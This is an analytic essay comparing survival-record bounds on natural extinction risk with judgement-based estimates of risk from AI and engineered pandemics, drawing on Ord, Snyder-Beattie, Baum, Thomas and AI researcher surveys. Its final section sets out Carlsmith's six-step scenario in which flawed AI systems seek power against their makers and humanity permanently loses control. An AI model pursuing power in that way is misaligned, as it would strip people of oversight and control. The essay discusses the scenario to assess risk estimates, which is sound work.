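# Comparing measured natural extinction risk with judged technological risk

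## What is being compared, and what is the objection?

Natural extinction risk is the chance that something independent of human technology, such as an asteroid or a supervolcano, will kill every human being. There are no past human extinctions to count, but people have survived for so long that the yearly chance can't plausibly be high. Technological risk is the chance of a catastrophe from human inventions. Researchers worry most about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and engineered pathogens, which are germs that someone has altered to spread or kill more effectively. Both are too new to have a useful survival record, so any number for their risk is a judgment. Writers on catastrophe often put the two sorts of number in a single list, which makes it easy to divide one by the other and conclude, for example, that AI is a thousand times more dangerous than nature. Critics object that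 this mixes unlike numbers and creates false confidence.

The best-known list of this kind comes from *The Precipice* (2020) by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord gives his own estimate of the chance that each hazard will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. An existential catastrophe, as he uses the term, destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction or in some other way.

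| Hazard | Ord's chance of existential catastrophe in the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| All natural risks together | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other human-made risks (nanotechnology, dystopias and so on) | 1 in 50 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
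| Unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human values) | 1 in 10 |
| Everything together | 1 in 6 |

Ord counts asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars as natural risks, according to the University of Oxford's profile of him, *We're all playing Russian roulette* (2020). He deliberately excludes ordinary pandemics because, as MichaelA points out in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), he thinks air travel and modern medicine have changed how disease spreads so much that our ancestors' survival is a poorer guide to pandemic risk.

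If the risks in the table are independent, they combine to roughly 18%, close to Ord's 1 in 6. AI alone accounts for more than half of that. Without the natural risks, the total would still round to 1 in 6. Ord acknowledges in the book that the total depends heavily on the few largest estimates, and that these are among the least well understood.

Ord also asks readers not to take the numbers as completely objective or precise, and says they are meant to show the right order of magnitude. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 are three orders of magnitude apart. In the caption to the table he adds that "each could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", which for AI gives a range from about 1 in 30 to 3 in 10. A commenter on MichaelA's post worked out where the 3 probably comes from. Ord rounds most of his figures to the nearest power of ten, and on a multiplicative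 scale the halfway point between neighbouring powers is a factor of √10, or roughly 3.2, from each. Being right to within a factor of 3 is therefore about the same as having the right order of magnitude.

MichaelA found even that claim surprisingly confident, and thought it might still be appropriate to doubt the order of magnitude after years of research. The doubt is also lopsided, because the true risk from AI could be a hundred or a thousand times lower than 1 in 10, but no more than ten times as high.

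In a February 2024 talk, published as *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that climate risk was down, nuclear risk was up, and the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed. He gave no new numbers because he had rounded his earlier estimates and "none of them have moved that far". On AI, he said the book had concentrated on game-playing systems that act as agents, and that this classic scenario didn't directly apply to the language models that had since taken over the field, which he called a big deal. He weighed this change and a surge of government interest against a worsening race between the largest technology companies, and found no clear direction for the overall risk. He therefore kept his estimate of 1 in 10 for AI even though much of the reasoning behind it had changed. That may well be right, but he gave no calculation that others could repeat. In a later podcast interview, The Generalist's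 *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, Ord still put the overall risk for the century at roughly one in six.

### What the figures mean

A frequency is the share of past cases in which something happened. Calculating one requires a reference class, which is the set of past cases to count, and a record of how each turned out. For volcanoes, researchers come fairly close to having both. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal puts the chance that Yellowstone will produce a caldera-forming eruption in the next fifty years at about 1 in 14,000, and describes this as the best of current scientific knowledge. Geologists who disagreed about that number could argue about the dates and deposits of past eruptions.

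A degree of belief, which philosophers also call a credence or a subjective probability, is how strongly a particular person expects something, on a scale from 0 to 1. It doesn't require a record of past events, though a sensible person will use one where it exists. In titotal's example, somebody who has never looked up the population of Tanzania still knows that it is more than ten people and less than a trillion, and can turn that partial knowledge into a guess. The guess adds some information but is likely to be poor. titotal thinks guesses about extinction are harder to make well, because a country's population has to fall somewhere between a few thousand and a billion or so, while the probability of an unprecedented event could be 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 billion.

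Forecasters can check their degrees of belief against events by defining each question precisely, setting a deadline, and seeing whether the things they called 10% likely happen about a tenth of the time. In *The problem with P(doom)* (short for "probability of doom"), the columnist Tim Harford (2026) observes that this method is not fully satisfactory when the prediction is the death of all humans.

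The outcome being estimated matters as much as its probability. Extinction is the death of all humans, though some surveys count any fall in population below 5,000. Ord's existential catastrophe also includes an irreversible collapse of civilisation and a permanent dystopia. *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, by the philosopher Greaves, starts from extinction and then works through several ways to define the wider idea, which suggests it is hard to pin down. Both definitions are demanding. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) notes that Ord thinks a disaster that kills billions is much likelier than one that ends humanity or wrecks civilisation for good, and only the latter counts towards his figures.

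Our long survival is weaker evidence about irreversible collapse or dystopia than about extinction, a limit that MichaelA reports Ord concedes. Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI covers all of these outcomes, so it is not the chance that AI will kill everybody. It is also unclear which AI threats the estimate includes. Ord concentrates on a system that seizes control of the future, but he also mentions a slow handover of power to machines and deliberate misuse, and MichaelA could not tell whether the 1 in 10 covers them.

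Differences in time period also complicate the comparison. Estimates of natural risk usually start as a yearly rate. If the chance of a disaster is p every year, the chance of getting through a century without one is (1 − p)^100, so the risk over the century is 1 − (1 − p)^100. For small p this is very nearly 100 × p. Yellowstone's 1 in 14,000 over fifty years is about 1 in 700,000 a year, or 1 in 7,000 a century. The approximation fails when the rate is large. A 1% yearly chance comes to 63% over a century, not 100%.

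A constant rate is a fair assumption for volcanoes but a bad one for technology, where the danger depends on what people build and when. According to Harford, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, recently put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% within the next decade. Ord's 1 in 10 covers a whole century and a broader outcome. At a constant rate, 10% a decade would become 65% a century, but someone who expects the danger to peak in the next few years and then pass would not be implying a risk that high.

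### The objection and the replies

The objection has three parts: the numbers differ in kind, they differ in reliability, and their ratio hides both differences.

The complaint about kind is that a frequency describes the world, while a degree of belief describes the person who holds it. In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that if they announced an 80% probability of aliens landing on Earth within ten years, no reader would take it seriously without asking for the evidence, because a probability has no authority by itself. Critics who press this point think that the figure for AI gains some unearned authority from appearing beside measured frequencies.

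Both figures could be valid probabilities and still differ in reliability, since one might be off by a factor of two or three and the other by a factor of ten thousand. titotal argues this using terrorism, for which there is far better data than for AI. Researchers compiled more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years and found a regular relationship between the number of deaths and how often attacks that deadly occur. If the trend continued up to the whole human population, the chance that terrorism causes extinction in the next fifty years would be 3 in a billion. titotal advises readers not to take that figure seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude in deaths and the extrapolation covers another seven, so a slight bend in the line would change the answer a thousandfold. There are too few deaths from AI to fit a line, and any such line would describe only today's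 systems.

An example in the same essay shows that estimates of natural risk also involve some judgement, so the contrast should not be drawn too sharply. Astronomers can estimate how often an asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs will hit the Earth, but nobody has a record that gives the chance that humanity would deflect it. I think this weakens the complaint about a difference in kind more than the complaint about reliability, because a figure that is part measurement and part guess can still be much better founded than one that is nearly all guess.

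Dividing 1 in 10 by 1 in 10,000 gives a ratio of 1,000. A reader who sees only the ratio can't tell that the numerator came from one man's judgement. The ratio is also only as reliable as the less certain of the two estimates. If the true figure for AI were 1 in 1,000, the ratio would be 10. Much of the worry about false confidence concerns this step, because people remember "a thousand times" and forget the caption that qualifies it.

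Critics have applied the objection to different things. Vaden Masrani, a machine-learning researcher, used it in 2020 and 2021 against charity comparisons that set measured benefits beside speculative ones. Narayanan and Kapoor, who contrast AI with asteroids, object to the use of AI forecasts in government policy and call those forecasts highly misleading. titotal objects to extinction estimates for any cause.

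The argument has now reached the general press. The most telling quotation in Harford's column is from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks. Hinton called a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two veteran critics of environmental alarm, urges readers to examine the assumptions and mathematics behind "seemingly precise and empirical claims about catastrophic risk". The philosopher Carissa Véliz goes further in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). She argues that predictions of AI catastrophe vary so widely because the people making them are clueless, and that the predictions therefore contain little information about the world. But she also says that the lower figures, from forecasters with good track records,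 are probably closer to the truth, which implies that the predictions contain some information.

One reply to the objection is that judgement is unavoidable, because a government that refuses to put a probability on AI catastrophe must still decide how much to spend on preventing it. The other is that the comparison still guides choices, because a thousandfold gap can shrink a great deal without changing which risk takes priority.

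The critic titotal agrees that invented numbers are unavoidable when the question is whether an engineered pandemic will wipe out humanity, and objects only that the results are uninformative. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about these risks, discusses the complaint that the estimates are "subjective probabilities, not verified frequencies" in *How do we make uncertainty usable*, on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet. She considers the complaint very wrong and misguided, but suggests that it might be more productive to look for numbers that ordinary risk management would accept.

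Using one scale also has a practical motive. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, that people tolerate the risks they are used to and fear new ones. A common scale could correct for both tendencies. Ord's own defence in *The Precipice* is that someone ten times more sceptical than he is, with an estimate of 1 in 100 for the risk from AI, should still regard it as a key global priority. That seems right at 1 in 100, but it is much less persuasive to someone who thinks the true figure could be 1 in a million.

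## How much of the natural-risk figure is measurement?

Parts of Ord's figure for natural extinction risk are well supported, but researchers infer it from how long humans have already survived, and they make several choices in doing so. Critics of his table tend to accept this figure as solid and argue mostly about his figure for AI.

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) gives the standard version of the inference. The paper also considers a different method, which is to list nature's hazards, estimate the chance that each one kills everybody, and add up the results. But no one could be sure the list was complete. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord points out that scientists only confirmed in 1960 that asteroids make impact craters, so a list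 drawn up in 1950 could easily have left asteroids out. Survival time avoids this problem because our ancestors' survival is evidence about any hazard that threatened them, whether or not anyone has identified it.

### Deriving the bound

If the chance of extinction is m in every year, the chance of surviving T years in a row is (1 − m)^T. When m is small, this is almost exactly e^(−mT), the form Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use. They start with T = 200,000 years, because fossils of anatomically modern humans from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old.

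If m had been 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would have been e^(−200), which is effectively zero. The chance would have been about one in a million at 1 in 14,000 a year, about one in ten at 1 in 87,000, and 82% at 1 in a million. We did last that long, so the high rates look very implausible and the low ones look consistent with our survival.

We can also work backwards from a survival probability to an extinction rate. If L is the lowest probability of surviving for T years that we are willing to accept, the maximum rate is ln(1/L)/T. With T at 200,000 years, an L of one in ten gives a maximum of about 1 in 87,000 per year, and an L of one in a million gives about 1 in 14,000. The choice of L is a judgement, but it has a fairly small effect, since making L 100,000 times smaller raises the maximum only sixfold.

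The choice of T matters more. The table gives the ceilings for four possible starting points. The century figures are the yearly ones multiplied by 100.

| Where the record starts | Length in years | Ceiling, allowing one-in-ten luck | Ceiling, allowing one-in-a-million luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 a year (1 in 870 a century) | 1 in 14,000 a year (1 in 140 a century) |
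| Early human fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 a year (1 in 1,400 a century) | 1 in 23,000 a year (1 in 230 a century) |
| Split between our lineage and the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 a year (1 in 2,600 a century) | 1 in 43,000 a year (1 in 430 a century) |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 a year (1 in 8,700 a century) | 1 in 140,000 a year (1 in 1,400 a century) |

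The same paper therefore supports upper limits from 1 in 140 to 1 in 8,700 a century, depending on whose survival is counted and how much luck seems believable. A short record gives only a weak limit, so this method can do little to constrain the risk from a technology that is a few decades old.

### From a ceiling to an estimate

The one-in-a-million figure is the chance that we would have survived if the true rate were 1 in 14,000, though it is easy to misread as the chance that the rate is that high. Statisticians call the probability of the evidence, assuming a hypothesis is true, a likelihood. To get the probability of the hypothesis itself, you also need a prior, which is how probable you thought each possible rate was before looking at the evidence.

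Snyder-Beattie and colleagues don't choose a prior, but they write that the yearly risk is "almost guaranteed" to be below 1 in 14,000 and "likely" to be below 1 in 87,000. The philosopher Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, notes that this isn't a full analysis, because someone whose prior strongly favoured high rates could look at the same record and still believe the rate is above 1 in 14,000. But our survival is about a million times less probable at that rate than at a negligible one, so that person would need to have started out more than a million to one in favour of the high rate, and it is hard to think of a reason to do so.

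Less eccentric priors still give different answers. Take T = 200,000 years and start with a uniform prior, which treats every annual rate between zero and one as equally probable. This prior is very pessimistic, because it puts 90% of the probability on rates above 1 in 10 a year, at which a species would almost certainly not last a century. The evidence lowers the average rate to 1/T, or 1 in 200,000 a year, which is about 1 in 2,000 a century. With this prior, the chance that the rate exceeds any given value m is e^(−mT), the same expression as the likelihood. The chance that the true rate is above 1 in 87,000 a year is therefore about 10%, and the chance that it is above 1 in 14,000 is about one in a million. The paper's confident wording is correct for anyone who starts from a uniform prior.

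Suppose instead that every order of magnitude is equally probable, starting from a lowest allowed rate, a, of one in a billion. A rate between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 is then as likely beforehand as one between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. This seems a more natural way to express ignorance about a quantity that could be tiny. The average rate after the evidence is 1/T divided by roughly ln(1/aT) − 0.58. The divisor is 7.9, so the average rate is about 1 in 1.6 million a year, or 1 in 16,000 a century. The chance that the rate is above 1 in 87,000 drops from 10% to about 0.4%.

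Two defensible priors therefore give answers that differ by a factor of eight. Before the evidence, their averages were already about ten times apart, and their medians were much further apart, at about 1 in 2 a year for the uniform prior and about 1 in 30,000 for the other. The record lowered both averages by a factor of more than 75,000. It rules out annual risks above roughly 1 in 14,000, so both answers must fall below that. Lowering the floor of the second prior from one in a billion to one in a trillion only moves its answer to about 1 in 3 million.

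Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, estimates annual risk by dividing 1 by three times the number of failure-free years, a rule from the literature on failures that have not yet happened. For 200,000 years it gives about 1 in 600,000 a year, which falls between the other two answers. A similar rule uses 2.5 instead of 3 and gives 1 in 500,000.

Our survival so far puts an upper limit on the natural extinction rate but no lower limit. At 1 in 2 million a year, our chance of lasting 200,000 years would have been 90%, and at 1 in 20 million it would have been 99%. Survival was likely at either rate, so it is only weak evidence for one over the other. Someone who believes for other reasons that the true rate is 1 in a billion will find nothing in the survival record to change their mind.

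### What the bound takes for granted

The derivation assumes a constant yearly risk. Fossil studies of many groups of species suggest that this is a decent approximation for extinction in general, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show that without this assumption, the bound still limits the average rate over the whole period. But if the risk had been 1 in 1,000 a year for just the last 500 years, our chance of surviving those years would still have been about 61%, and nothing in the long record would rule it out. The argument therefore requires that natural risk today is no higher than it was for most of the past, which is easy to accept for asteroids and exploding stars.

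The longer records in the table need a further assumption about who counts as "us". The Moroccan fossil has a somewhat more primitive braincase than the Ethiopian ones. The two-million-year record is for the genus *Homo*, which survives as long as any one of its species does. Several of its species died out in that time, some probably because of our own ancestors, but none of those extinctions counts as a failure in the record of the genus. So the figure of 1 in 870,000 is an upper limit on the risk of losing the whole genus. It applies to *Homo sapiens* only if our species is now about as hard to wipe out as the whole genus used to be. That may be true, since we live on every continent and eat almost anything, but showing it requires an argument from ecology.

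The cross-checks in the same paper support this. The highest estimate for mammals in the fossil record is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for a typical species. According to the paper, this is consistent with its bound, and it is well below 1 in 87,000. However, it exceeds the tightest ceiling, 1 in 870,000. Other fossil estimates are several times lower. For hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct close relatives, the median species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. At a constant risk, those lifespans imply an extinction risk of roughly 1 in 900,000 to 1 in 1.4 million a year, or 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 14,000 a century.

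Catastrophe frequencies provide another check, because a hazard that would kill everyone should not strike more often than the ceiling allows. Asteroids at least 5 km across arrive about once in 6 million years. Flood basalts, the enormous lava flows that geologists link to mass extinctions, occur every 20 to 30 million years. The five great mass extinctions took place over 541 million years. All of these are far rarer than the bound requires. Supervolcanic eruptions, which eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, are more common, and one recent estimate puts them at one every 17,000 years. That is slightly less frequent than the 1 in 14,000 ceiling, although Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe it as more frequent. The estimated rate is still well above 1 in 87,000, so if that bound is right, most such eruptions can't be fatal to the species. The Toba eruption in Indonesia,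 about 74,000 years ago, is good evidence that they aren't. It was the largest of the past two million years, and archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived both before and after it.

### Survivorship

One objection would undermine the whole method if it were correct. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argue in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* that observers can only ever find that their own species has survived so far, so this finding shouldn't reassure them. The objection resembles the one against interviewing only centenarians to learn whether a diet is healthy.

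Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer with a model in which, after humans first appear, some further development, such as language or writing, has to happen before anyone can do science. They then recalculate the bound, given that humans lasted long enough to reach that stage. If the development happens by chance at a constant rate, the correction is small however slow that rate is. The one-in-ten ceiling rises from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000, and the one-in-a-million ceiling from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

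If extinction were a constant danger, the few lineages that produced scientists would mostly be those that did so very quickly. Suppose extinction typically came after 1,000 years, while science typically took a million. The scientists who did appear would then look back on about 1,000 years of history. We look back on 200,000 years, which is hard to square with a high extinction rate, even after allowing for our luck in surviving.

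The defence fails if science can't arrive early. In a model where it takes exactly 200,000 years, every scientist sees a 200,000-year record whatever the risk, so the record carries no information about it. The paper argues that this model is unrealistic. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be less than 1 in 100 million, and anyone willing to accept such a fluke should also allow a tiny chance that science came early. The paper also cites archaeological evidence. Modern behaviour such as symbolic art became widespread in Europe and western Asia around 45,000 years ago, but there are signs of art and advanced tools in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago. A process whose timing varied by more than 100,000 years between regions probably didn't take a fixed amount of time.

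Thomas goes further and denies that there is any bias to correct. He imagines Jill, a Martian whose existence doesn't depend on the fate of the Earth. She studies our fossils and sees that humans have lasted 200,000 years. She has no reason to ignore this, so she reasonably concludes that the extinction rate is low. A human called Jack has the same fossils and background knowledge. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas can't see how that could be evidence about extinction rates. So Jack should reach Jill's conclusion.

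Thomas also explains why the formal correction seemed to make a difference. It takes as given that humans lasted long enough to become scientists, and measures only what the rest of the record adds. But lasting that long is already evidence of a low extinction rate. When he includes that evidence, the likelihood becomes the original one multiplied by a constant, so the original ceiling is unchanged.

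Thomas admits that part of his argument rests on a disputed view about how people should reason when they don't know who they are. If he is wrong, the bound still changes by less than a factor of two, unless science had almost no chance of arriving early. Survivorship bias looks like the least damaging of the doubts about the natural-risk figure.

### Baum's objection

Baum, who directs research at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, has a more practical objection. He accepts that asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions are roughly as frequent as ever, since it would be a strange coincidence if they had intensified just as civilisation appeared. But he argues that risk also depends on who is exposed to a hazard and how vulnerable they are, and a population that relies on power grids and global trade is vulnerable in ways that hunter-gatherers weren't.

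Solar storms are his clearest example. The storm of 1859 disrupted telegraphs, and estimates of how often storms that large occur range from once a century to once every 500 years. For nearly all of human history such a storm would have harmed nobody. Today it could damage electricity networks, pipelines and satellites, with estimates of up to trillions of dollars in losses and several years to recover. Larger storms hit in 660 BCE, 775 CE and 994 CE. At the estimated rates, our ancestors lived through between 400 and 2,000 storms on the scale of 1859, but their survival is not evidence of how a modern economy would cope with one.

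Other cases involve weapons. In 1967 a solar storm interfered with an American missile-warning radar in Alaska, and US forces suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming it ahead of an attack. Baum also counts seven occasions between 1990 and 2018 when an object from space hit the atmosphere or ground and prompted some kind of military reaction. An impact that would have mattered little in the Stone Age could now start a nuclear war by mistake.

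The record may be misleading for disease. A lethal germ in prehistory might have wiped out one isolated band and left nothing for archaeologists to find, whereas the same germ today could reach every city through air travel. Baum concludes that even a high present risk of extinction from natural pandemics would be compatible with our long survival.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues anticipated this objection. They reply that their bound only covers risks that have stayed constant or declined, but that it still helps with the others. Suppose someone claims that natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone each year. The purely natural part can't exceed the bound, so modern conditions must have multiplied the risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 on the tightest bound. Anyone making the claim has to explain that increase. If human activity has more than doubled a risk, most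 of that risk is human in origin, and it arguably should be counted as technological.

This is a fair answer for extinction, but if every natural shock that modern fragility makes worse counts as technological risk, the natural figure stays low partly by definition. It becomes the chance that an asteroid or a germ would cause human extinction in a world without modern technology, rather than in the world as it is. The two chances are close for a 10 km asteroid but could be very different for a germ. Ord avoids some of the difficulty by leaving pandemics out of his natural total.

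A better reply is that most of Baum's cases are about the collapse of civilisation. A solar storm doesn't harm human bodies, and people lived without electricity for almost all of the 200,000 years in question. To show that a failed grid could lead to extinction, you would need to explain why no group anywhere managed to feed itself afterwards. Baum suggests this might happen in a hypothetical future with no subsistence farmers. He also grants that modern life has made some hazards less dangerous, through medicine, a larger and more dispersed population, and telescopes that can spot asteroids early. He doesn't claim to have measured the net effect, and says only that some natural risks may be large.

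He also concedes that the record is informative about natural hazards that no one could survive. If such a hazard were common, we would almost certainly not be here. Stellar explosions are the only one he knows of, and he cites an estimate that the chance of one close enough to threaten the Earth is about 3 in a billion a year.

The objection therefore matters most when someone uses the bound for something wider than extinction. Civilisation has existed for about 10,000 years and the present global one for far less, so 200,000 years of human survival has little bearing on the chance that it collapses for good. Baum's analysis depends on how bad collapse is compared with extinction. The bound covers most of the danger if survivors nearly always rebuild, because collapse then hardly affects humanity's long-term prospects, but it misses much of the danger if they often don't. Ord's definition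 of existential catastrophe includes permanent collapse, so, strictly speaking, the survival bound doesn't cap the natural figures in his table.

### Where "empirical" fits

Ord didn't derive those figures from the survival record. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he put the chance of a supervolcanic eruption above the 1,000 cubic kilometre threshold at about 1 in 200 per century, an estimate that comes from geology. He put the chance that such an eruption happens and causes an existential catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 per century. This implies that he expects about one in fifty of these eruptions to cause an existential catastrophe, and no one has data on that fraction.

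History does slightly limit how likely a supervolcanic eruption is to kill everyone. At a rate of 1 in 200 a century, humans have probably lived through about ten of these eruptions. If each had carried a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving all ten would have been about one in ten. A chance much above one in five therefore looks doubtful, but history doesn't rule out lower ones, including one in fifty. Yet Ord puts the risk from supervolcanoes alone at about 1 in 10,000, the same as his total for all natural risks.

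Asteroids are better understood, but Ord's estimate of their risk still includes judgement. He reports that the chance of an asteroid at least 10 km across hitting Earth is about 1 in 1.5 million in an average century. Astronomers believe they have found all four asteroids of that size with orbits near Earth's, and none is on course to hit us in the next hundred years, so he puts the chance for the coming century at most at a hundredth of the average.

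His estimate for asteroids and comets together is still 1 in a million, because comets are harder to spot, astronomers have found only about 95% of the asteroids between 1 and 10 km across, and nobody knows how many people would survive an impact. He told the interviewers that he can stand by the scientific numbers, and that the table contains his "own subjective estimates".

The ceiling on extinction risk from hazards our ancestors also faced is therefore empirical. It is around 1 in 870 per century if we count only our own species' survival. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 is better described as a judgement informed by a good deal of evidence. It is well below the ceiling and close to the rate at which other hominin species disappeared.

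## Where do the figures for AI and engineered pandemics come from?

AI and engineered germs are too new for a survival bound to limit their estimated risk much, so researchers have to get their figures in other ways. In their Normal Tech essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: count past cases, reason from a model both sides trust, or rely on judgement.

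Insurers estimate risk by counting past accidents among similar drivers in the same city. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that choosing a different group of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. Their example of a model comes from a Sherlock Holmes story, in which a thief is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. If nothing distinguishes the busts, each has a 1 in 6 chance of holding the jewel, and calculating this requires no record of earlier jewel thefts.

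Estimates of asteroid risk combine observation with modelling. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer impacts become as their energy increases, so they can extend the pattern to impacts too rare for anyone to have seen. Researchers then use physical models to estimate how big an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. This method works because asteroids obey the same physical laws whatever people do. Estimating how many people would survive still takes some judgement, but the earlier steps rest mostly on measurement.

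There is neither a set of comparable cases nor a trusted model for estimating the risk from AI. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. That is slightly too strong, since several of our hominin relatives died out, some of them probably because of a more capable species. But one suggestive precedent isn't enough to calculate a probability, and anyone who used the industrial revolution instead would estimate a much lower risk. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro, though unprecedented, could still be classed as a failed negotiation or as a country leaving an international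 agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor think an AI catastrophe would have much less in common with past events than a Greek exit would.

Attempts to build a model have the same problem. Some forecasters assume that an AI as capable as a person would need about as many computations as a human brain performs, and then estimate that number. Even if the assumption and the estimate were both right, the result would help predict when such a system might arrive, but not whether people could control it.

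That leaves judgement as the source of these figures. Narayanan and Kapoor add that judgement still needs past cases or a model behind it, and only lets the forecaster leave that basis unexplained. Researchers have tried to make judgement more systematic by asking many people, splitting the question into parts, and starting from data on smaller events.

### Asking AI researchers

The most quoted figures come from AI Impacts, the research group behind Katja Grace's surveys. According to the journal version by Grace, Korzekwa and others, 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues gave predictions in October 2023. One question asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a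 mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures.

Only 1,321 people answered that version of the question, because AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to different wordings. It says in its *FAQ* that this lets it check the answers against each other. If one group puts the risk within a hundred years at 5%, another group's estimate for all time should be at least as high. All three wordings produced a median of 5% or 10%.

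AI Impacts collected answers for the next round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the details. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general question the median was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across all three wordings, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The blogger Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the lower quartile as 1% and the upper as 25%, so the middle half of the answers covers a 25-fold range.

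Researchers' median estimate of the risk doubled in about a year, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points, which is probably a fairer measure of how much opinion changed. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few of them change their minds. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the wording, so a small change in answers could have moved the median between the two.

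A survey like this measures what published AI researchers say when asked for a probability, though the result depends partly on who replied. A larger sample would measure their answers more precisely, but it would not measure the risk itself, because each answer is one person's judgement, made without a record of past cases.

The same survey shows how much the answers can depend on the question. In December 2024, respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave even odds for 2098. An occupation is mostly a bundle of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts doesn't fully understand the gap either, though the two questions differ in definitions and phrasing. The extinction figures come from the same people and the same kind of question,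 so they may also depend on the wording.

The results also depend on who takes part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers invited in 2023. He declined after reading the questions, and said in *Scientific American*'s "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks" that many of them took the viewpoint of people already worried about existential risk. The 2024 sample may lean the other way, since AI Impacts thinks it under-represents researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less at those venues. Self-selection can have a very large effect. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a slightly altered version of the 2023 question, and their mean answer was 50.5%.

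*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports asking 241 language models from 33 developers the survey question. Their median answer was 10%. That matches the latest human median but isn't independent support for it, because language models learn from text written by people, including a great deal about this subject. Giving the models more room to reason barely changed their estimates.

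Individual insiders' figures are harder to combine because each has its own conditions. Besides Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) records about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no time span. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who accepts Williams's figure, but thinks a slowdown has an even chance of happening and would remove the danger, should put the overall risk at 35%.

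### Multiplying a chain of steps

Instead of asking for a single number, a forecaster can list the things that would all have to happen, estimate the chance of each one given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the results. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in a report on AI systems that seek power against their makers' wishes. His argument has six steps:

1. By 2070, people know how to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its strategic position, and can afford to.
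2. They have strong reasons to build and use it.
3. Systems that reliably do what their makers intend turn out to be much harder to build than ones that merely seem good enough to use.
4. Some of the flawed systems go after power and do enormous damage.
5. The damage spreads until humanity has permanently lost control of its future.
6. That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe.

To illustrate with values that are not Carlsmith's, giving each of the six steps a probability of 60% produces 0.6^6, or about 4.7%. At 80% a step the result is 26%, and at 40% it is 0.4%. Two people who differ by a factor of two at every step therefore reach final estimates that differ by a factor of 64, although neither would look unreasonable on any single step.

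The evidence is much better for some steps than for others. Companies are already spending heavily to build and sell capable systems, so the second step is close to an observed fact. Engineers can run experiments that bear on the third. No one has observed anything like the fifth, so a forecaster has little to go on except arguments about what a very capable system could do and how people would respond. Multiplying the steps' probabilities gives a single number that doesn't reflect these differences.

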